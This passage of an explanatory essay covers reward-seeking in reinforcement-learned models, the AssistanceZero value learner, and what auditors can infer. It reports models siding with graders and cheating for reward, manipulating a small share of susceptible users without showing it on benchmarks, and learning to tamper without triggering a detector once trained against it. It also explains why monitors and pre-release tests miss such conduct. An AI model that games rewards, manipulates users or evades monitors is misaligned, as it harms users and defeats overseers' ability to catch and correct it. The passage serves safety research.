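The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. Its preference between other pairs of authorities changed little, so the trend wasn't a general increase in obedience. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

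These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose choices depend heavily on what it thinks its grader rewards. They count against any general assurance that trained models won't pursue reward, but they don't show that the later o3 model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

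### Building an explicit value learner

Some researchers have trained systems that do predict the utility function and plan with the prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues built one for an assistance game, a kind of game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human and the assistant build a house in a world based on Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human knows the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

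The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a network to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. It uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. This resembles Dewey's value-learning agent, with the predicted plan in place of $P_2$. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, had to learn to predict the plan and act on it at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Its best version built only about 7% of the house.

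Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the usual ways of training language models. One was trained to predict human building actions, and the other was trained the same way and then fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. The first two columns of figures come from tests with a simulated human, and the ratings come from real players.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating by real players (out of 5) |
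|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. It built the walls too high, and after a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The comparison doesn't include full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues found hard to apply because a rater can't easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

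The experiment tested whether an explicit value learner can be useful, but did not test whether it stays open to correction. The human's plan never changed. The assistant started with a good prior because the training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, and it learned from a realistic simulated human based on recordings of five people. In most settings, a designer would have neither the prior nor the simulated human. In one variant of PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and they warn that this could give it a reason to stop the human from building.

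They propose training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user. But this replaces the risk that it learns to influence people with the risk that it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Such a system is also limited in what it can achieve efficiently. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the assistant sees the human's actions but not the facts the human knows. Their algorithms guarantee the pair about 63% (a fraction $1 - 1/e$) of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Halving the shortfall per round can therefore take 16 times as many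 rounds. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher fraction is computationally intractable.

### What an auditor can infer

A test that catches tampering is good evidence that the system will tamper under similar conditions, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that it won't. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, their scores did not differ from the original's. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores without making the model much less harmful.

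Averages can miss such behaviour when few users are susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model manipulates all of them, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no manipulation. A better test is to compare the model's responses to pairs of users who differ in a single trait. Williams and colleagues add that the test conversations need to resemble the ones used in training, which usually only the developer can see.

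A detector can also stop working once a system is trained against it. The tampering detector in REALab caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But when Uesato and colleagues used it to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to tamper without triggering it in 46% of episodes. Monitors also caught a smaller share of cheating by Khursheed and colleagues' constitution-trained models than by the original model after the same training. A model that has learned the rules may therefore be harder to catch when it breaks them.

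GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, which partly reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says an outside evaluator can't rule this out by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Even METR's evaluation wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

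These experiments also do not show whether a system's learning process is riggable. An auditor could compare expected weights for AssistanceZero, because its network gives a probability for each type of block in each position. A language model trained by RLHF has no such explicit probabilities, so the auditor must rely on its behaviour, its written reasoning and whatever researchers can decode from its internal activity.
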